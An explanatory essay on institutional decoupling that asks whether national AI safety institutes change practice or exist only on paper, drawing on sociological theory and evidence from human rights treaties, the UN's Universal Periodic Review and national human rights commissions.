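# Do internationally promoted AI safety institutions change practice, or only exist on paper?

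## Why governments copy institutions and why practice may not follow

Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a lasting gap between a formal structure or promise and what people do in practice. For example, a school's teachers may not teach its official curriculum, or a government may found an agency but give it no work. Over the past decade, governments have adopted national AI strategies, AI committees and, more recently, AI safety institutes (state-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI models and study their risks), often with encouragement from international organisations, summits and donors. The question is whether these bodies change what governments or frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) do. Sociologists who study how institutions spread between countries would expect many of the new bodies to exist mainly on paper.

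That expectation goes back to a 1977 argument about schools, hospitals and bus companies. One of its authors later helped extend the argument to states.

### Legitimacy and the avoidance of inspection

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations have so many departments, job titles and written procedures when this formal structure seemed to have so little influence on the work. Field research had repeatedly found that staff broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. These findings conflicted with the theories of the day, which held that organisations adopt formal structure because it coordinates complicated work efficiently.

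Their answer is legitimacy, the general belief that an organisation is a proper one of its kind. People in modern societies hold firm views about which structures a responsible organisation must have. Meyer and Rowan call these views myths because people take them for granted without checking what the structures do for the work. A firm puts up No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them, because it would look negligent without them. Another hires economists to produce econometric analyses. Perhaps nobody reads or believes the analyses, but they reassure investors and let managers show that they were prudent if the plan fails. Organisations that lack the expected structures face costs such as higher insurance premiums and legal liability, while those that have them gain money and support and survive longer, whether or not the structures work.

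The structure can then conflict with the work, because general rules do not fit every case. A bus company must serve its required routes with or without passengers, and an official curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room. The rules also contradict one another, since they come from different parts of society. Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organisation's leaders could deal with this openly. Leaders who refuse the rules lose the support that comes with them. Leaders who shut out the outside world and follow the rules to the letter soon disappoint everyone they have to deal with. Admitting that the structure does not fit the work gives up the organisation's legitimacy, and promising reform concedes that the present structure is wrong.

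So leaders keep the formal structure but let the work diverge from it. Managers delegate tasks to professionals and do not supervise them closely. Goals become vague, or turn into categories that anyone can satisfy: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Data on results disappear from view. Above all, leaders avoid inspection or turn it into a ceremony, because a serious inspection would record the gap between the structure and the work. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments help them by accepting credentials and stated aims at face value, since that is more stable than checking.

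Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They argued that people who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind it to make things come out right, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society badly overall. They also said their argument applies less where outsiders can easily judge the product, since a customer can inspect and reject a car more easily than anyone can discredit a high-school graduate. An AI safety institute is more like a school than a car factory because its product is a lower chance of harm from AI models, which ministers cannot see or count.

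### Three routes to the same form

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organisation would keep up a form that does little for its work. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, examined why so many organisations choose the same form. According to Stanford GSB's article *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell used to see colourfully dressed students go into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out looking like businesspeople, and he and DiMaggio wanted to know what makes organisations do much the same. They used the term isomorphism for the process by which organisations come to look alike through pressure, imitation or shared professional norms, and later work applied the idea to states.

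Coercive pressure to copy an institution comes from someone with power or money. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of research, gives the example of a state that will pay grants only to organisations with a particular accounting system. Mimetic copying happens when leaders who do not know what to do copy a peer who seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share a training and carry the same idea of correct practice from one employer to the next. Any of these could lead a government to set up an AI institute. A lender might ask for an AI strategy before it funds a digital programme. Ministers who cannot tell where AI is heading might copy a country that seems to know, and officials who attend the same conferences might propose the same organisational structure at home.

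The reason an organisation adopts a policy has some bearing on whether it puts the policy into practice. In the studies that Boxenbaum and Jonsson collect, organisations more often adopt policies only on paper when they are under strong coercion, and more often still when they distrust whoever applies it. Westphal and Zajac found that companies that adopted long-term pay plans for chief executives late, under pressure to conform, were less likely than early adopters to put them into effect. The traditional explanation is that early adopters want the practical benefits, while late adopters want to be seen to conform. Kennedy and Fiss later disputed this explanation, having found both motives in both groups. If the pattern carries over from companies to states, and it may not, national AI institutes set up late are less likely to change practice than the early ones.

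DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 article on isomorphism is the most cited in its journal's history, yet Boxenbaum and Jonsson found only a few studies that checked whether organisations in a field do grow more alike, and little agreement on what has to become alike. A study of public organisations in Britain found a great deal of isomorphism when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. In American higher education, the programmes that colleges offered became more varied as the field matured. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that the idea needs more work before anyone could properly falsify it. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell never meant to claim that convergence matters more than divergence. Two AI institutes with the same name may therefore do quite different things,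 so one has to check what each of them does.

### From organisations to states

Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) extended the argument to governments in *World Society and the Nation-State*. They argue that states adopt globally shared models of what a proper state looks like, largely regardless of their domestic needs. This view is now known as world society theory. They ask the reader to imagine that explorers discover an unknown society on an island. Even without knowing its history or customs, one can predict that it will soon have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, a census with standard categories, economic statistics, schools, and laws against the usual forms of discrimination. International organisations will arrive to explain how all of this works.

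The island is invented, but the article also draws on real cases. Women's university enrolment rose quickly everywhere, in about the same period. If countries had expanded their universities to suit their own economies and cultures, it should have risen in some kinds of country well before others. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, needed a common format for enrolment figures and chose six years of primary school followed by two stages of three years each. Over the following decades, many countries rebuilt their school systems around that format, generally without asking whether it was the best way to teach children.

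Decoupling, in which practice departs from formal policy, is almost inevitable because a government can create an education ministry by decree but needs money, buildings and trained teachers to run schools. When a government cannot deliver a service, Meyer and colleagues expect it to plan one instead, and when it cannot manage even a plan, to write the principle into the constitution. The resulting cynicism mostly leads to more planning. Writers on development use the term isomorphic mimicry when a government copies the outward form of a working institution without its function. Governments likewise need far fewer resources to write a national AI strategy than to run a safety institute that tests frontier models.

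The same article also describes how a goal adopted on paper can come to affect practice. Once a government has proclaimed a goal, people at home can hold it to that goal, and they find allies abroad. A new environment agency gives work to environmental engineers, planners and activist groups, who then have their own reasons to want it to function. An agency that began as a façade may gain supporters this way, but evidence is needed to tell whether it does, because world society theory alone can't settle the question.

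### Two places where the gap can open

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling because a body can fail even when everyone in it does the job. In policy-practice decoupling, the kind described in Meyer and Rowan's article, an organisation adopts a rule or body but does not carry it out or use it. In means-ends decoupling, people carry out the rule as written, but it does not produce the intended result. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, cite as an example the British police, who introduced part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

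Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two kinds of decoupling, though researchers had paid it less attention. Auditors, funders and the public now check more, so it is harder to adopt a policy without implementing it. Jabbouri and colleagues describe a sequence in which monitoring grows, organisations move from adopting policies for show to implementing them in earnest, and the gap reappears between what people do and what they were trying to achieve. When nobody can trace how an organisation's activities lead to its goals, Bromley and Powell expect it to become more complex internally, reform itself endlessly, and often divert resources from its core goals.

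The distinction affects how to repair an institution. Inspectors can catch an institute that does no testing, but more inspection will not help one that tests diligently with methods that miss the dangerous behaviour, and may make things worse by taking up the testers' time. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that research on corporate social responsibility should move on from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying how those programmes affect the environment and society.

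### Unwilling, unable or still learning

An empty office looks the same whatever the reason for it, and scholars have offered at least three.

The most cynical explanation is that the government never meant to comply. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, set out the reasoning for treaties. Ratifying a human rights treaty gives a government legitimacy, and leaders know that the committees monitoring it cannot punish anyone. Once most states have joined, staying out looks deviant, so more governments join with no plan to comply. If this explains AI institutions, governments will skip even easy steps, such as appointing a chair or requesting access to models. The gap between policy and practice will be as wide in rich countries as in poor ones. New bodies will appear shortly before summits and reviews, and practice will change only when somebody can penalize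 governments for not complying. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, question the usual assumption among theorists of decoupling that the policymakers who promote a practice sincerely believe in it. A donor, too, might be content with a strategy document to show for its money.

A government may also be sincere but lack the means to act, like one that has an education ministry but no teachers. One would expect its officials to do the tasks that need little money or skill, leave the rest undone, ask for help, and use it when it comes. The gap between institution and practice should be widest where money and skills are scarcest, and a budget or a team of engineers should narrow it fairly soon. Because an unwilling government has good reason to claim it lacks resources, the better test is whether a government does the easy tasks, such as writing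 a letter.

The hopeful account is that practice catches up late. Constructivist scholars of international relations hold that officials who deal with international bodies gradually come to accept the norms those bodies promote. Hironaka, in *Greening the Globe*, gives a broader version drawn from environmental policy. She compares the causes of improvement to a swarm of bees. Laws, ministries, campaigners, scientists, consumers and journalists each have a weak effect, but the effects reinforce one another and can improve conditions a good deal without any one being decisive. She argues that researchers usually look instead for a smoking gun, a single treaty or agency that caused a single improvement, and declare the policy a failure when they don't find one. On her account, older bodies should do more than young ones, and the gap between institutions and practice should narrow over years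 without any dramatic event. Practice may also improve in countries that never founded such a body, because the same influences reach them.

Hironaka's account is the hardest of the three to refute because its defenders can always answer a disappointing result by saying that change needs more time. For AI institutes that are only a few years old, that answer will often sound fair. The account is testable only if its defenders say in advance when the gap between paper and practice should have closed.

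Real cases mix the explanations. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating across the firm, some of the decoupling was deliberate and some emerged unplanned. Governments are at least as loosely organised. The foreign ministry that signs a declaration on AI seldom controls the budget for carrying it out, so practice can fall short of the declaration without anyone having decided that it should.

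### Four questions for any institution

Four questions, asked in order, show how far an institution has progressed. Did the government found it through a legal or official act, with a stated task? Did the government equip it with the money, staff, powers and access suited to that task? Did anyone use it, meaning that it did its work and a decision-maker took the results into account? Did behaviour change, meaning that a ministry or company did something it would not otherwise have done?

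Suppose a government announces an institute at a summit and gives it the job of evaluating advanced AI models. Two years later, the institute has five staff, one published report, and no more access to developers' models than the public has.

This is a case of policy-practice decoupling, because the government founded the institute but hardly equipped it. Five people can follow the research and write a good summary, but they cannot carry out pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it, without access to the models. The institute published a report, but that doesn't show that anyone used it. Someone would have had to act on the report, for example if the procurement office rewrote its contracts after reading it, and even that would be a smaller use than the announced one. The institute cannot have changed the release of a model through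 tests, because it never ran any.

An institute's website will not show why its practice falls short of its stated role. If the government never asked developers for access to their models, unwillingness is the more likely explanation. If it asked, the developers refused, and it had no law to compel them, it lacked the capacity. If the institute's staff has grown to forty by the fourth year and two developers have given it access to their models, it fell short earlier because it was still learning.

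Now suppose the same institute has eighty engineers and early access, and tests every major model as its mandate requires. Developers thank it for its findings and release their models on schedule, unchanged. That could be means-ends decoupling, or it could be that none of the models needed fixing. Only cases where the institute found a problem and the developer had a commercial reason to ignore it can show which explanation is right. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) makes a related distinction, within organisations that use AI, between visible governance (committees, policies, job titles) and the actual ability to change or stop a system. An advisory committee without a veto is an example of visible governance. The paper also proposes that adding layers of governance can reduce control by spreading authority across too many offices, but it is conceptual and offers no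 data for this.

Behaviour may change after a government founds a safety institute without the institute having caused the change. Governments that found institutes probably already had more expertise and more concern about AI than governments that did not, just as states, according to some legal scholars, tend to ratify treaties that already suit them. This is a selection effect, a difference that existed before adoption but can be mistaken for a result of it. Because of it, simply comparing countries with and without an institute cannot show what the institute achieved.

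## Human rights treaties: ratification and repression

Human rights treaties make a good first test of decoupling because most governments have ratified them, and outside monitors have reported on governments' conduct every year since the 1970s. By 2001, 191 states had joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child and 124 the Convention against Torture. Each of the six core United Nations treaties has a monitoring committee, but states equipped these committees only to collect and publish information. Researchers still disagree about whether governments repress people less after ratifying.

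### More treaties, more reported repression

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui gathered records on 153 states from 1976 to 1999, with a yearly grade for each state from 1 (most repressive) to 5 (least). A 5 means that the rule of law is secure and torture is rare. A 3 means that political imprisonment is extensive and political murder may be common. A 1 means terror against the whole population. Coders based the grades on annual human rights reports, mostly from the US State Department and sometimes from Amnesty International, and the later dispute is mainly about this choice of source.

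The two researchers then examined how a state's grade varied with the number of core treaties it had ratified and the number of international non-governmental organisations (INGOs, such as Amnesty International) to which its citizens belonged. They used an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. In this model, each state has a position on a continuous scale of respect for rights, the grade records only which band that position falls in, and each factor moves the position up or down. They held constant a state's wealth, trade, population, level of democracy and past grade.

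Across 2,058 state-years (one state in one year), each additional treaty ratified was associated with a position 0.069 lower on that scale. States that had ratified more treaties repressed people more than otherwise similar states that had ratified fewer. Each INGO membership was associated with a position 0.0003 higher, so about 230 memberships were enough to offset one treaty. The average state had about 495 memberships, and the best connected had 3,127.

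Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also converted these figures into probabilities. An otherwise average autocracy with a typical number of INGO memberships had a 28% chance of being graded 3 ("widespread repression") if it had ratified no treaties, and 42% if it had ratified all six. For a democracy, the chance rose from 18% to 30%. More INGO memberships lowered the risk for both.

The treaty result is much weaker when the comparison accounts for differences between years. Ratifications and reports of abuse both increased over the period, so pooling all the years can make two separate trends look connected. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui gave each year its own baseline, the treaty coefficient shrank from -0.069 to -0.034 and was no longer statistically significant, while the INGO coefficient rose to 0.0005. That version also dropped the past grade, so the yearly baselines may not explain the whole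 change. But a version that kept the past grade and only separated the Cold War from the years after it gave a similar treaty coefficient of -0.043. The 2005 results are fairly good evidence that ratification did not improve grades, but much weaker evidence that it worsened them.

### A shield for governments and a lever for activists

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call their explanation the "paradox of empty promises". Guatemala ratified the first of six core treaties in 1982, at a time of political murder and extensive political imprisonment, and had ratified the rest by 1992. Violations became extreme in 1994 and 1995. Iraq had ratified five of the six by 1994, when Amnesty International described repression there as extreme and systematic.

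A repressive government gains legitimacy by ratifying a human rights treaty, which makes it harder for other governments to press it for anything more. If nobody enforces the treaty, the government can then use it as cover for more severe repression. Many of the core treaties came into force during the Cold War, when a government could often count on a superpower to defend or ignore what it did at home. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call it "radical decoupling" when practice moves in the opposite direction from the treaty. They concede that their figures can't distinguish a government that uses a treaty as cover from one that was already becoming more violent and on which the treaty had no effect.

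Activists can still use these empty promises to put pressure on governments. As more states ratify, governments find it harder to dismiss criticism as interference in domestic affairs, and campaigners can embarrass them by citing the principles they signed. Chilean activists worked with Amnesty International to publicise forced disappearances, and Indonesian groups worked with the International Commission of Jurists to campaign for the release of political prisoners. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that international NGOs supply the enforcement that the treaties lack, and that they put pressure on governments whether or not those governments have ratified. Meyer and colleagues had similarly expected that an institution founded for show could acquire supporters who want it to work.

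The statistics test this second half of the paradox only indirectly. The researchers counted memberships in all INGOs, including groups with no interest in human rights. Their model also doesn't test whether INGOs achieve more in states that have ratified, as one would expect if they used the treaty to press governments. And a government that lets its citizens join thousands of foreign organisations is probably more tolerant to begin with.

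### Monitors who became stricter

All of these results depend on grades based on reports that changed a great deal over the period. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, tried to explain why average grades had hardly moved in 35 years, although democracy had spread and monitoring had improved. He argued that governments had become less repressive, but that monitors had become stricter at about the same pace. He calls the expectations against which monitors judge governments the "standard of accountability".

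Over time, monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places, and classified more acts as abuse. Amnesty International concentrated on political prisoners in the 1960s and 1970s, and did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents there had frequently made opponents disappear before then. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment. The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala had 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. Coders recorded frequent torture in 1981, some torture in 1991 and frequent torture again in 2001. Torture may have become more common in the 1990s, or the State Department may just have found out more about it.

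Human rights reports can become more detailed without abuse getting worse. Political Science Now's *How do new technologies make tracking human rights over time more complicated?* describes research by Park, Greene and Colaresi, who used software to map the topics in reports by the State Department, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. As information increased, the reports divided each right into more specific parts. A report that once mentioned workers' rights in general might now describe particular working conditions, even if those conditions were no worse.

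Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had anticipated part of this problem. They picked 15 states at random and compared the State Department's passages on torture from three years before each state ratified the Convention against Torture, the year it ratified, and three years after. They concluded that reporting did not systematically increase, but their own figures cast doubt on this. Of the 14 states that had ratified, 11 had a longer passage three years after ratification than three years before, and the average length rose from about 256 words to about 551. The passage on Zambia grew from 144 words to 1,566 while the country's grade stayed the same. Because the sample included no comparison group of states that had not ratified, nobody can tell from it whether ratification led to longer passages or reports were getting longer everywhere. Either would be a problem for a study that relies on the reports.

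### How to correct for a moving standard

Fariss's correction combines 13 measures of repression covering 1949 to 2010. Eight come from annual human rights reports, which their publishers never revise. The other five are lists of extreme events, such as genocides and mass killings, which their compilers update when historians, journalists or truth commissions discover more. Fariss assumed that the compilers had applied the same standard throughout, which let him use the lists as a fixed baseline.

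Fariss uses a latent variable model, which estimates an unobservable quantity from several imperfect measures of it. The quantity here is a state's true respect for rights, θ. Each measure has cut points, α, the levels of respect that separate one grade from the next. The probability that a state receives a given grade or a worse one is F(α − βθ), where F is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability, and β is how strongly the measure is related to true respect. Earlier models kept every cut point fixed, but Fariss let those for the report-based measures change from year to year and kept the rest fixed.

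In an invented example, there are 100 states, β is 1, and monitors give only two grades, good and bad.

| | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| True respect for rights (θ) | 0 | 1 |
| Monitors' cut point for a good grade | 0 | 1 |
| States with a good grade | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed cut point for a mass killing | −2 | −2 |
| States with a mass killing | 12 | 5 |

The number of states on the list of mass killings fell from 12 to 5. With the cut point for killings fixed at −2, this implies that respect rose by one unit. Monitors could then have given the same number of good grades only if their own cut point also rose by one unit. A researcher who has only the grades and assumes that the monitors' cut point stayed at 0 will conclude that nothing changed.

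The treaty result can change sign in the same way. Suppose a government ratifies six treaties between 1980 and 2000, and its respect for rights rises by half a unit while the monitors' cut point rises by a full unit. The government has fallen half a unit relative to the cut point, so its grade probably gets worse. Pooling the years will then show more treaties alongside more repression, even though the government's conduct improved.

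With the corrected measure, Fariss found that respect for rights had improved over time and that states that had ratified the Convention against Torture respected rights more than other states. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, Fariss (2017) extended the finding about ratification to UN human rights treaties more generally and showed that it held under several ways of measuring and modelling it.

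### Objections to the correction

The political scientists David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged the correction in 2018. Cingranelli had helped create one of the sets of report-based grades that Fariss used. The two argued that the improvement came almost entirely from the lists of mass killings. They got the same upward trend after replacing the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers. The improvement disappeared when they changed the model so that every measure could carry similar weight.

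They object to the assumption in the numerical example that mass killing and torture are two signs of one underlying quantity. If a government stops massacring villagers but tortures as many prisoners as before, the model's estimate of its overall record will improve. Fariss replied in 2019 that his critics had confused how monitors write their reports, which he was describing, with how academics turn those reports into grades. He also presented simulations and other models of change over time that again showed improvement.

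Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, examined both stages. They trained 29 computer models to predict a state's grade from the text of its report, using ten years of reports for each model, and tested them all on reports from 2012 to 2016. Accuracy improved by roughly 20 to 30 per cent as the training reports became more recent, and the models trained on the oldest reports predicted grades that were too lenient. If a given text had always led to the same grade, models trained on old reports should have been as accurate as those trained on recent ones.

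Arnon and colleagues next checked whether the coders had become stricter. In 2016, they gave each coder 50 to 60 reports about 2005, mixed with a similar number about 2015, with every obvious clue to the date removed. The researchers found no evidence that these coders graded the 2005 reports differently from the coders who had first read them in 2006. By elimination, the researchers concluded that the change came from the monitors. This supports Fariss, although coders could have become stricter before 2006, which the experiment did not test.

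They found that the standard had shifted for torture and political imprisonment but hardly at all for extrajudicial killings and disappearances, whereas Fariss had found a shift for all of these except political imprisonment. So monitors probably did become stricter, at least about torture, but the estimate of how much stricter depends on how far one trusts the lists of killings as a baseline. Comparing reports from the same year avoids much of this argument, since a general rise in strictness affects all of them. In that comparison, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's treaty effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

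### Which governments ratify

Governments choose whether to ratify treaties, so even perfect measurements of their human rights records would not settle whether treaties work. Imagine a treaty that has no effect and 20 governments, ten of which respect rights and ten of which don't. If eight of the respectful governments and four of the repressive ones ratify, two-thirds of the ratifiers will respect rights, compared with a quarter of the others, and the treaty will seem to work very well. If repressive governments are keener to ratify, perhaps because they have more need of legitimacy, the same treaty will seem to do harm. Some governments that support a treaty also never ratify it because they can't overcome opposition at home, and their good conduct then makes non-ratifiers look better.

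This selection effect could explain both the negative result of 2005 and Fariss's positive one. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tried to rule it out by relating each state's grade to its treaties and other characteristics one or more years earlier, and got much the same result. That check can help show that ratification came before repression, but a government planning a crackdown may ratify first. Controlling for the past grade also helps, because it compares states with similar records, but a state's record does not show what a new government intends.

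The Journalist's Resource quotes Fariss as saying that governments that protect rights may be more likely to ratify the torture convention, that the convention may improve protection, or that both may be true. His firmest conclusion is that "the treaty is not merely cover for human rights abusers".

### Reviews in an order drawn by lot

Better evidence comes from a procedure whose timing most governments could not choose. In 2006 the UN General Assembly created the Universal Periodic Review, which examines every member state's human rights record in turn. The Human Rights Council drew lots within each region in September 2007 to decide the order. Before each review, UN bodies and campaign groups submit reports. The government then sends a delegation to Geneva, where other governments question it for three and a half hours. They make about 150 recommendations on average but cannot impose penalties.

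Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used the lottery to compare states under review in a given year with states that were not, from 2008 to 2020. Because chance largely decided which states were in each group, the groups should have been alike in other respects, and he found they were on the characteristics he could measure. The exceptions to the lottery were 56 states whose review year the Council fixed according to when their terms as members ended, and Switzerland and Colombia, which volunteered to go early.

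Governments granted amnesties to political opponents in 2.43% of country-years without a review and 4.44% of those with one. In review years, the chance that a government would begin trials of its own officials for human rights violations rose from 13.5% to 18.2%, and governments were less likely to grant their officials amnesty for past violations. Governments set up 28 truth commissions to investigate past abuses in years without a review, but only one in a review year, when about seven would have been expected at the ordinary rate.

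None of these changes appeared in the years before a review or lasted into the years after it. Schmidt also found no effect in either direction on torture, political killings or overall respect for rights. This is evidence against the idea that scrutiny makes governments more repressive, at least in the short run, but it also means that the reviews did not make people measurably safer. He points out that ministers often have little control over the police and soldiers who commit abuses, and that some abuses come from poor training or overloaded courts, which a review does not fix. Because the reviews took place as planned, this looks like means-ends decoupling, whereas an empty ratification is policy-practice decoupling.

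Schmidt argues that governments under review take steps that make them look compliant and avoid steps that could expose new evidence against them. Cost does not explain this pattern, since announcing a truth commission costs a government about as little as freeing prisoners or starting a trial. But the lack of truth commissions may simply reflect what other governments asked about. In the first two rounds of reviews, only six of their comments mentioned a truth commission, while 503 mentioned impunity.

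Schmidt reran the lottery 10,000 times on a computer to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large as the real ones. The finding on amnesties for opponents held even when he kept the 56 states with fixed review years in those years, but the findings on trials and truth commissions were less robust to that test. Individual cases can be hard to interpret. In January 2013, Israel became the first state to miss its review. When its delegation appeared in October, it announced that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Israel described the releases as a confidence-building measure, and the United States had helped to broker an earlier one, so the review may have affected only the timing.

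Schmidt's study of the lottery also addresses a narrower question than the treaty studies did. Since every state takes part in the reviews, he could measure what happens when a government's turn comes, but not what would happen without them. His comparison would not detect a lasting improvement in all states, such as world society theory predicts.

### Recorded abuse and actual abuse

The number of recorded abuses depends on how many occur and what share of them monitors find. Suppose a country has 100 cases of torture a year and monitors record 20% of them, or 20 cases. The government then ratifies a treaty, opens its prisons to visitors and reduces torture to 60 cases, of which monitors now record half, or 30. Torture has fallen by 40% but recorded torture has risen by 50%, so a researcher with only the records would call the treaty a case of radical decoupling. The records can also make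 a treaty look more effective than it is, if a government ratifies it and then hides its prisoners better.

Measuring decoupling therefore requires evidence that does not change with the amount of scrutiny. Fariss tried using lists of atrocities that historians keep correcting, and Arnon and colleagues had today's coders grade old reports. Schmidt avoided the problem in part by looking at trials and amnesties, which are easier to observe than torture. Each method has limits, but all three are better than reading the trend directly from the monitors' reports.

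AI safety institutes will raise the same difficulty. Once testers get access to a developer's models, they will find flaws that nobody had looked for, and the number of reported flaws may rise even as the models become safer. A country without an institute may report hardly any. To tell whether a developer's models have improved, testers would have to run the same tests on its old and new models.

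## National human rights commissions

National human rights institutions are permanent state bodies, mostly commissions or ombudsmen, meant to protect human rights at home. To found one, a government has to hire staff and give them an office and some powers, whereas ratifying a treaty takes little more than a vote and a signature. Seven countries had such an institution in 1978, and 110 had one in 2004. They are the closest precedent for AI safety institutes, though a human rights commission mainly watches the government that funds it, while an AI safety institute mainly tests private companies' products.

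### Who persuaded governments

The Paris Principles, a short text drafted at a 1991 meeting in Paris, set out what a national human rights commission should look like. The United Nations General Assembly adopted them in 1993 in a non-binding resolution, but nearly 120 countries have founded a commission or ombudsman of this kind. Most of these bodies can take complaints from individuals, and many also comment on draft laws.

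Dongwook Kim (2013), in *International Nongovernmental Organizations and the Global Diffusion of National Human Rights Institutions*, used event-history analysis to study why countries set up human rights commissions. This method follows each country year by year until it sets up a commission, and estimates how the chance of its doing so in a given year depends on its circumstances. Kim found that international nongovernmental organisations made adoption more likely, even after controlling for other factors. World society theorists would expect this, since they think such organisations spread worldwide models.

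The same finding makes it harder to work out what commissions achieve. If INGOs persuade governments to found commissions and also restrain those governments directly, as Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argued, countries with commissions will have better human rights records than countries without them, even if the commissions do nothing.

### A rise in recorded abuse, then a fall

In *Conditional Decoupling*, the sociologists Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez (2013) examined the human rights records of more than 120 countries from 1981 to 2004. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, where Ramirez taught, recorded torture, unlawful killing and arbitrary imprisonment rose in the first years after a government founded a commission and fell after about five years, whether or not the government had been sincere. Cole and Ramirez found no improvement in voting rights or in freedom of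 speech, assembly and religion.

Ramirez attributes the early rise to increased reporting. He compares a new commission to a workplace policy on sexual harassment. Complaints go up at first because people feel able to make them, and incidents go down later as the policy takes effect. Governments may instead have abused more people in those years. A government might use its new commission as cover for abuse, as Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suspected governments do with treaties they ratify, or it might set one up during a crisis that was already getting worse.

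We can't settle this from the records alone. Suppose monitors record 50 cases of torture in the year before a commission opens, 100 in its first year and 45 in its sixth. Two quite different histories could have produced these invented figures.

| | Recorded cases | Actual cases if the share recorded doubled from 25% to 50% | Actual cases if the share recorded stayed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before founding | 50 | 200 | 200 |
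| First year | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Sixth year | 45 | 90 | 180 |

If Ramirez is right about the early rise, torture fell by more than half while recorded torture fell by a tenth, so conditions improved more than the records suggest. If he is wrong, people endured some terrible years and ended up only slightly better off, and the later fall may only reflect the end of the crisis.

Abuses that are hard to hide would provide better evidence. Police can torture prisoners in secret for years, but a killing usually leaves a body and a family asking questions. If better reporting explains the rise, recorded torture should go up much more than recorded killings, and commissions that handle complaints should produce a bigger early rise than those that only advise ministers. A rise that began before the commission opened would count against Ramirez.

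The later fall is better supported than his explanation of the early rise. Monitors became stricter over these decades, which should have made a country's record look worse the longer its commission had existed, but the records improved.

Argentina, one of two countries that Cole and Ramirez studied in depth, doesn't fully fit the reporting explanation. After a change of government, it set up a commission to investigate past abuses. In the 1990s an economic downturn led to a return of excessive force, torture and arbitrary detention, which by Stanford's account was real abuse and not just better reporting. Further reforms followed under Néstor Kirchner, who became president in 2003, and reports of abuse again rose and then declined. Cole and Ramirez's data end in 2004, so their statistical result excludes most of that last decline, which also happened in a period of greater economic stability.

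Ramirez attributes the lack of progress on civil and political rights to disagreement among countries. Nearly every country accepts that torture and extrajudicial killing are serious wrongs, but countries differ over free speech and voting. Self-interest could also explain the pattern. A ruler can stay in power after ending beatings in police stations, but might lose it after allowing a free press and a fair election. If self-interest is the reason, commissions change behaviour most where the change threatens the government least, and AI safety institutes may likewise have less influence when they ask a company to delay a profitable model.

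### Suharto's commission

The other country was Indonesia. President Suharto had ruled it as a dictator for about 25 years when he created a human rights commission in 1993, just before an international conference on human rights. He appointed generals to it, although any serious inquiry into Indonesian abuses would have had to investigate the military. Critics said he only wanted to make the country look good, and both the timing and the appointments support that view.

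The commission's members nevertheless began to identify prisoners whom the authorities had jailed without a clear charge or trial. Ramirez told Stanford that the members took their role "at least somewhat seriously", and that five years later abuses had declined overall.

One can only guess at the members' reasons. Someone with the title of human rights commissioner probably receives letters from prisoners' families and meets foreign counterparts who ask what happened to the prisoners. Meyer and colleagues expected an institution set up as a façade to gain supporters, and in Indonesia some of those supporters seem to have been the commission's own members.

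It is much harder to credit the commission with the decline in abuse. In 1998, five years after the commission was founded, an economic collapse and mass protests forced Suharto to resign, and Indonesia began to democratise. The decline was also uneven, since soldiers and militias killed more than a thousand people in East Timor in 1999, around the time of its vote for independence. A single case can't separate the effect of a commission from the effect of a dictator's fall. Indonesia is good evidence that people may use an institution even if its founder never meant them to, but weak evidence that the institution then changes how a state behaves.

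### Commissions combined with the torture convention

If commissions do reduce torture, they probably do so by exposing it, because torturers usually work in secret. The political scientist Ryan Welch reasoned that a commission could give courts and campaigners the information they need to hold a government to the Convention against Torture. In his study of 153 countries from 1981 to 2007, states that had ratified the convention were substantially less likely to be among the worst torturers if they had a commission.

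In a footnote, Welch reports a result in the opposite direction. His model predicted that a country that already had a commission would have a worse record if it ratified the convention. The two results are compatible, as another invented example shows. Higher numbers in the example mean more severe torture.

| | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Convention not ratified | 0 | 0 |
| Convention ratified | 3 | 1 |

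The torture figure is 3 for countries that ratified the convention without founding a commission, 1 for countries that did both, and 0 for countries that only founded a commission. Commissions look useful only because the first group has such a bad record. That may be because repressive governments were keen to ratify, in which case the difference existed before the commissions and they did not cause it.

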